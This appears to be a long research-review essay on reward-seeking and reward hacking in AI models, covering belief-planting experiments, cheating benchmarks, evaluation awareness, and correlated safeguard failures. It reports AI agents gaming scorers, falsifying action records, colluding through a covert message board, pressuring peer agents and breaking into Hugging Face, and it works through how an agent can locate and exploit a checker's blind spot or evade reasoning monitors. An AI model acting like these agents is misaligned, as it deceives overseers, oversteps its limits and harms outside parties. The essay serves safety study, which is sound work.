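A more direct way to test whether a model has a particular aim is to change which behaviour would serve that aim and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to reward-seeking. A model that aims to serve its users behaves identically to one that aims to serve its grader as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

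Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognize that it is being tested. In one such trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore planted the belief by fine-tuning the model under study on about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. A language model generated these from the researchers' description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher marks to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The documents covered only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, so the model under study had no behaviour to imitate.

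Planting a single belief gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may write more of them on the assumption that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European Union law requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions.

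To avoid this, each copy of the model learns two opposing preferences at once. In one copy, the grader prefers some feature *f* and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is the share of outputs that have the feature, the grader gap is

*R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*).

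The gap is 100 percentage points if a model always follows the grader, −100 if it always follows users, and zero if neither belief affects its behaviour. Before averaging over many tasks, the researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds, because a feature that already appears in nearly every output has little room to become more common.

They tested the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified which authority each model served.

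### The rise over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise from early to late versions, though more on some evaluations than on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

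Another experiment tested a moral choice. An agent had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
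|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. Random failure cannot explain this, because the two late copies started from the same model and did the same task. The late version often stated in its reasoning that it was choosing what it believed the grader rewarded.

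Before the researchers planted any beliefs, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed completion was rewarded. Planting the opposite belief made the model mostly honest, and it broke its promise 9% of the time. That rate would look reassuring in an ordinary honesty test, but it depends on what the model thinks the test rewards. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

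Both sets of documents brought the early version's rate well below where it had started, perhaps because they made honesty and promises more prominent in general. This affects the levels in the table more than the difference between them.

The experiments cover one training run of a 2025 model that had not yet had any safety training, and they use mostly coding tasks. The two sets of documents might also differ in some unnoticed way that makes the grader more persuasive. In some environments the models rarely recalled the planted beliefs, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

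### Narrow habits and broad aims

The researchers also measured models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained to reward-hack. In one based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the gap on list comprehensions rose from an average of 33 points before that training to 86 after. Using list comprehensions is not cheating, so the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in general. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly.

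The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points. It may have had some tendency to follow graders, or the documents may have favoured the grader slightly. The rise to 86 is stronger evidence than either number alone, because any slant in the documents would affect both measurements.

Cheating does not by itself show that a model is thinking about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, points out that a model can reward-hack from a narrow learned habit, such as adding a command that skips any difficult test, without reasoning about how anyone scores its work. It adds that a reward-seeker can also behave well if it thinks good behaviour earns the reward.

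The skipped tests are still adversarial errors, because training favoured them for getting past the grader. But the habit does not depend on what the model now believes about the grader, so the two copies would skip tests equally often. The grader gap can therefore help a developer judge whether fixing one flaw will be enough, as it is with the habit of writing tables.

Models' written reasoning gives weaker evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes in the benchmark described earlier included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits in their reasoning as legitimate problem-solving. So most of these exploits were not accidental, but the models may have misjudged what the task allowed rather than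 meant to deceive.

A model's actions can also contradict its stated reasons. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After a checking program had rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's files. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at them, then opened one in its next step. This behaviour was inconsistent, and in that sense a hot mess, but it was also a step towards a better score.

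### Incidents in real work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models showed they knew users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. METR has since looked for misbehaviour by models inside the companies that build them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

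- Means are the harmful things an agent is able to do. Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.
- Motive is whether an agent would try. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished.
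- Opportunity is whether an attempt would succeed against the safeguards. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a rogue AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

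The finding on motive is the most relevant to whether failures are directed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It did find failures directed at finishing the task at hand, or appearing to finish it. These failures are neither random nor examples of the long-term scheming that Hägele and colleagues consider less likely.

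The assessment was voluntary, which limits what it can establish. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without any announcement. It could also remove non-public details from the report. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

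The catalogue shows that directed failures happen, but not how common they are. METR includes only deliberate acts, which rules out random failures. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from system cards, Anthropic's published reports on its models. That number depends on how much Anthropic disclosed, so it is weak evidence of how its models compare with others. However, METR excluded evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases better evidence about ordinary work.

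The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more systematic count, using a language model to review whole runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for actions outside the permitted scope. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

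### The same scenarios, very different rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models on the same set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

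OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often. The lowest rates are based on very few cases of cheating. If each model had 125 runs, 0.8% is a single run, and a model with a true rate of nearly 4% would cheat in at most one run about one time in 20. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Sampling error this large cannot explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

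Every model faced the same scenarios, so the supply of flaws cannot explain the difference in cheating rates either. But a model's cheating rate depends on its ability as well as its willingness, because it has to find a flaw before it can use it. A model that finds a fifth of the flaws and uses half of those will cheat 10% of the time, as will one that finds every flaw and uses a tenth of them. If the first model becomes capable enough to find them all, its rate will rise to 50% with no change in its willingness.

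*CheatBench* separates finding a way to cheat from using it. Its tasks contain a planted clue that leads to something the agent should not use, such as another candidate's story in a writing test. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but following it does. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer clues than three newer models from the same companies, and cheated less often once they had found one. The newer models were therefore both more able and more willing to cheat.

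More capable models do not always cheat more. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated 14.1% of the time, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated 4.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated between 8.0% and 19.5% of the time, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Changes in how the companies trained the newer models probably explain the drop, though a more capable model can also complete more tasks without cheating.

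A model's tendency to exploit flaws partly carries over from one set of flaws to another. Overall cheating scores in *CheatBench* ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75%. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two in both tests.

Within *CheatBench*, however, a model's cheating rate varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, which tempted it with an archive containing a claimed proof, and never in five of the other categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games. In an analysis of variance on the published rates, for nine agents in the nine categories that count acts of cheating, the agent accounts for about 37% of the variation and the category for 24%. The remaining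 39% comes from particular combinations of agent and category, plus chance. An agent's overall score therefore leaves out most of what determines whether it will cheat on a given task.

The harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and the wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose harness instead of the one Meta supplied, the model's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of the prompt from asking agents to beat the best chess algorithms to asking them to show their chess ability against other players.

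A low cheating rate also does not mean that a model is reliable in other ways. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were among the strongest models on this test, with attacks succeeding only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. However, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

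How often a model cheats in use depends on how many tasks contain a flaw it can exploit, as well as on how inclined it is to cheat. Over a million tasks, a model that takes 0.8% of its opportunities to cheat will do so 8,000 times if every task offers one, while a model that takes 62.8% will cheat only about 63 times if one task in 10,000 does. Removing flaws, as Thaman did, can therefore greatly reduce cheating even by a model that is inclined to cheat.

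The calculation treats the number of flaws as fixed, which is reasonable when agents use only the flaws they happen to find. But some agents already search for them. Phan and colleagues cite an AISI finding that agents probed the evaluation software itself to see whether it would reveal the solution.

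## What a system must know about the safeguard

An agent that probes its evaluation software is trying to learn about the safeguard. How much it must learn to exploit a residual error depends on how many attempts it gets, whether it can see the results, and the consequences of a failed attempt. It may also be wrong about the safeguard. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked for days to get around a check that did not exist, as far as outside investigators could establish.

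### What there is to know

A model could know five separate things about the checker that misreads harmful instructions in tables:

- that a checker exists
- what it looks for, such as instructions for making a weapon
- where it errs, which is in tables
- whether it is running now, since the developers might use it only in tests
- whether the last attempt got through

A model can know some facts about a safeguard without knowing others. A blocked answer shows that a checker exists, but not what triggered the block. A published paper may explain what a checker looks for, but not whether a particular company uses it.

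A deliberate search can succeed with very little knowledge of the safeguard. Suppose a model can write in ten formats, and a checker misses 90% of harmful instructions in tables but catches all of them in the other nine formats. Three agents each make 100 attempts to get harmful instructions past the checker.

- The first knows about the weakness and always uses tables. About 90 of its attempts succeed.
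- The second knows nothing about the weakness but can see whether each attempt worked. It tries the formats in turn until one gets through, which takes fewer than seven attempts on average, and then keeps using that format. About 85 of its attempts succeed.
- The third knows nothing about the weakness and never sees a result, so it picks a format at random each time. About nine of its attempts succeed.

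Seeing the results is therefore almost as useful as knowing the weakness from the start, and the second agent does not need to know what the checker looks for.

This changes if the first blocked attempt ends the run or alerts a person. The agent that knows about tables then has a 90% chance of success, and the other two have a 9% chance. Knowing what the checker looks for becomes more valuable, because it can narrow the choice of format. An agent that can rule out five of the nine safe formats has an 18% chance.

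Ruling out five formats leaves five, one of which is tables, so the agent picks tables a fifth of the time.

An agent that knows when the checker is off can wait until then to misbehave, so it does not need to find an error in the checker. This kind of knowledge also undermines testing the most. Suppose a model can tell tests from real use 99% of the time and behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. It will misbehave in 1% of tests and 99% of real uses.

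### How training can replace this knowledge

When training rewards a model for getting past the checker, the model doesn't need to know any of the five things. The training algorithm receives the result of every attempt through the reward, and a failed attempt has almost no downside.

The resulting habit of writing tables is less flexible than knowledge of the checker would be. The model will keep writing tables when the checker is off, unless it was trained with the checker both on and off and had some way to tell which was the case.

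Training can also produce this knowledge. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that if thinking about the grader helps a model score well on many tasks, training may strengthen that thinking. Developers have therefore started to measure how often their models think about graders and tests.

### Thoughts about graders inside the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes how researchers looked for thoughts about graders that the model did not write down. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across its reinforcement learning and recorded its internal activity at 50 random tokens in each. A tool translated each recording into a short text description, and a classifier based on Claude judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's output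 mentioned grading.

They also looked for "exploitative" awareness, where the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended, and found it in 0.5% of all episodes. This figure includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, so it is not a tenth of the 5%.

The 5% could be too low or too high. If a thought about the grader shows up in 1% of an episode's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But if the classifier wrongly flags one description in 1,000, and one flag is enough to count an episode, it would flag about 5% of episodes even if the model never thought about graders.

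Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the translation tool is not simply inventing these unwritten thoughts about graders, but Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. The result is also an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model.

Anthropic separately tested whether recognizing a test changes how the model behaves. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that distinguish, for example, a prompt about an AI being tested from one about an AI in an ordinary conversation. When they suppressed these patterns in 200 simulated scenarios, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, increased moderately.

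Some of that increase probably came from disrupting the model generally. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had a similar but mostly smaller effect, and all of these interventions made the model's output worse. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being evaluated may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

### Thoughts about tests in written reasoning

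OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. Another model reads the reasoning to decide whether either has occurred. OpenAI cautions that this is an interpretation of the text and cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

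The table compares Anthropic's result with several measurements of how often OpenAI's models wrote that they might be in a test.

| Model | Setting | What the measure detects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training episodes | Unwritten thoughts about a grader | About 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Written awareness of being tested | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Written awareness of being tested | 9.6% |
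| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests | Written awareness of being tested | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests | Written awareness of being tested | 41.1% to 50.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's rate of awareness was four to five times as high in Apollo's tests, which looked for deception and sabotage, as in the coding simulation. A rate of awareness therefore needs a stated distribution of cases, just as an error rate does. Apollo's lower figure for Astra comes from the same reasoning setting as the figure for GPT-5.5, and its higher figure comes from Astra's maximum setting. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

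OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding simulation. Astra produced 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions over all 54,218 tasks, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model wrote about being tested. The improvement therefore isn't explained by awareness that the models put in writing. Unwritten awareness could still explain it, since Anthropic's results suggest that models can think they are being tested without writing it down.

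A safeguard can work less well just because the system knows it exists. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only the reasoning.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Thezvi concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A few models are weak evidence for "always", but developers would be unwise to assume that future models won't recognize tests.

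These measures all concern whether a model thinks a grader or test is present. They don't establish whether the model knows where the grader errs or whether its beliefs about the grader are true.

A system's false beliefs can matter as much as what it knows. For OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks, but it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated in earlier real incidents before acting outside their task.

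### An accidental message board

The incident of July 2026 began with an accident two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent needed online files for its task but could not reach them. The agent tried to get internet access through a shared repository that agents used to install software. It failed, but incidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem realized that it could use the repository to contact other agents, and left a note asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the repository as a message board.

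OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and the shared repository was a residual error in that safeguard. The first agent left its file there by chance. Within a week, other agents were using the repository because it let them communicate.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents using the repository this way through a monitoring tool, but those on duty advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the repository down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. On 8 July, agents found a different way to leave messages in the new copy.

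Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for looking for such channels, though nobody has established that it did.

### A search for ways to satisfy the scorer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to establish in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

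OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they calculated.

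So the agents had found a real error in the scorer without knowing it was one. Seeing a single score would have corrected them, but each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could see its score and tell the others.

They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its record. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, METR believes that most activity on the board went into three projects:

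- replacing the programs with versions that agents could break into in the intended way
- falsifying the records of what agents had done
- interfering with the scoring itself

One agent coordinated much of this work. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that originated with it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain falsified records. The falsified records METR noticed were small, obvious tests, though it could have missed subtler ones. METR found no sign that agents had managed to change earlier entries, which a "poisoned" agent would have needed to do. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to satisfy the scorer they imagined.

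The agents also tried to obtain the feedback they lacked. Some agents near the end of their budgets submitted their work in ways meant to send the others information about the scoring. At least one revealed a small detail of how the scorer started up. These experiments could make an agent fail its own task, so coordinators looked for volunteers and sometimes pressured them, arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose.

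One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance of success. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". If METR is right about the scorer, the agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag. Its false belief led it to underrate its chances, which made it more willing to take the risk.

The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer reading the whole transcript would also have seen. METR is not sure why. It suggests that, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, the models may have learned not to worry about graders reading it. They may also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If training is the explanation, the agents learned something about what graders look at without anyone telling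 them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Agents on the board aimed to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

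METR had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
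| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful to share.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some held back. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and took no part. One chose not to restart or delete the company's servers, but kept using login details it had no right to use. Another asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first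 dropped the idea.

METR found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

The attack slowed on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

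### How far the evidence goes

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, and many were millions of tokens long, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. METR cannot rule out that it was deliberately misleading.

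The number of messages comes from stored files, so it is more reliable than the count of 700 attackers and the list of motives, which both depend on Sol's reading. The motives also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined and could remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR could not run the research model behind most of the activity, and its remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

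The transcripts also come only from agents that used the message board, about 1,200 out of at least tens of thousands. The share of board users that took part in the attack therefore does not show how often an agent with an impossible task would cheat if it worked alone.

### What the false belief changed

The agents' attack on Hugging Face depended more on their beliefs about the scorer than on how it actually worked. If they had known how it worked, they could have submitted their calculated flags and finished. OpenAI would have had some inflated scores, but the agents would have had far less reason to attack.

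Testers could have discovered that the scorer accepted calculated flags and estimated how often agents would submit one. Neither finding would have let them predict that agents would spend days trying to defeat a different check, or would attack another company to learn about that check. To anticipate this, OpenAI would have needed to know what its agents believed about the scorer and what they were willing to do about it.

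The false belief discouraged the agents from using the exploit that would probably have worked, but they kept trying to cheat and looked for another way. A check that a developer announces but does not run can deter an agent only if getting round it seems hopeless or too much work. These agents had days to look for a way round and could share whatever they learned, and many of them had tasks with no intended solution.

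## When harm requires several errors together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a filter over its answers and have a second model review its actions, so that harm follows only if all three miss the same case. If each misses 1% of harmful cases, and the misses are independent, all three miss together in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

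or one harmful case in a million.

Now suppose that none of the three safeguards can read instructions in tables, and that 0.5% of harmful cases are in tables. Together they then miss at least 0.5% of harmful cases, 5,000 times the earlier figure. Adding ten more safeguards with the same flaw would leave the joint rate at 0.5%. Removing every other kind of error would halve each safeguard's own miss rate but hardly change the joint rate.

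Someone trying to get past the safeguards looks for cases that all three miss. If the misses are independent and the searcher learns only whether an output got through, finding such a case takes about a million random tries. If the searcher can also see which safeguard blocked each attempt, and can get past them separately, for example by changing the wording for one and the format for another, each takes about 100 tries, or 300 in total. Three safeguards make an accident 10,000 times rarer than one does, but they only triple this searcher's work. The work would be greater if the wording that defeats one safeguard triggered another. If the safeguards share the flaw with tables, about 200 random tries are enough, even when the searcher can't see which safeguard blocked an attempt.

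### How independent real safeguards are

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often gates that check an AI agent's actions fail together. One gate was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions, including 560 that the gates should block.

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 cases, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the cases would be missed by both. The observed figure was 1.3%, or seven cases. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would put the overlap at 1.1%, but both missed 5.2% of the cases, or 29.

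Yang converts such results into an effective number of independent layers,

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate),

where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the gates' separate rates. By this formula, the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1 layers, and the two judges about 1.3.

A gate's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to a group of judges. Extending the rules to cover cloud services cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but the extension caught no additional cases that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of cases by itself, yet it caught two or three of the cases that each group had missed.

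Some of the overlap in the judges' errors comes from cases that are hard for any judge. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty, and the remainder does not prove that the judges share a blind spot. The numbers also depend on the cases. The rules' miss rate was 52.9% on a set of actions from a field they did not target.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the gates. Yang warns that a score near two layers is no assurance against an attacker who targets the cases every gate misses. For instance, the attacker could write an action that matches none of the rules and then try to fool the judge.

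Shared errors may also become more common as AI does more of the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If the models have similar blind spots, the tester may never try the case that the writer overlooked. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a repetition of their experiment in which five coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the program, and these also had substantial failures in common. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

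### Alignment methods that could fail together

The same problem affects methods for making a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions are:

- developers' unwillingness to pay the cost of a safe method
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- models that pretend to be aligned from early in training
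- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly
- tasks where judging the work is not much easier than doing it
- training for good behaviour that generalizes in dangerous ways

The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each method.

| Method | How it works | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | 5 |
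| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 |
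| Scientist AI | A system makes predictions without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into current training, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. If one of those five held, using all three methods would add little protection over using just one. Dangerous generalization could defeat every method except Scientist AI. It is the only weakness that debate and representation engineering clearly share, so Dung and Mai consider those two a promising pair if developers can make them work together.

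The two authors stress how uncertain these exploratory judgements are. In discussing iterated amplification, they write that the weaker models might deceive people or collude, which contradicts their table, where the method has neither problem.

Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together. Independence is hard to defend because several of the conditions concern AI development in general. If judging advanced work is no easier for people than doing it, every method that relies on their judgement has a problem at the same time.

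### Training against helpers that can be fooled

Training can make shared errors more common by rewarding them. The research nonprofit FAR.AI made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful main system relied on helper systems to train or check it. FAR.AI believed that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit any machine learning system then used for non-trivial tasks. If so, the main system might exploit its helpers.

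Researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays at a superhuman level. The new program won 97% of its games, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not protect it from an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

FAR.AI rated alignment plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit a helper. It considered reward models and debate high-risk because the helper supplies the training signal, so the main system earns reward by fooling it. It considered imitating human examples less risky because a model would gain little by fooling anyone. In iterated amplification, a model questions copies of itself, so it may be able to predict which questions would mislead them, but it also has an incentive to avoid those questions.

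A model has less opportunity to learn by trial and error how to evade tools that only audit it after training. But if developers use an audit to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, they start to select for models whose flaws the audit misses.

These ratings were subjective, and 2023's systems are far behind current ones. But the cases of reward hacking found since then fit FAR.AI's concern about helpers that supply the reward.

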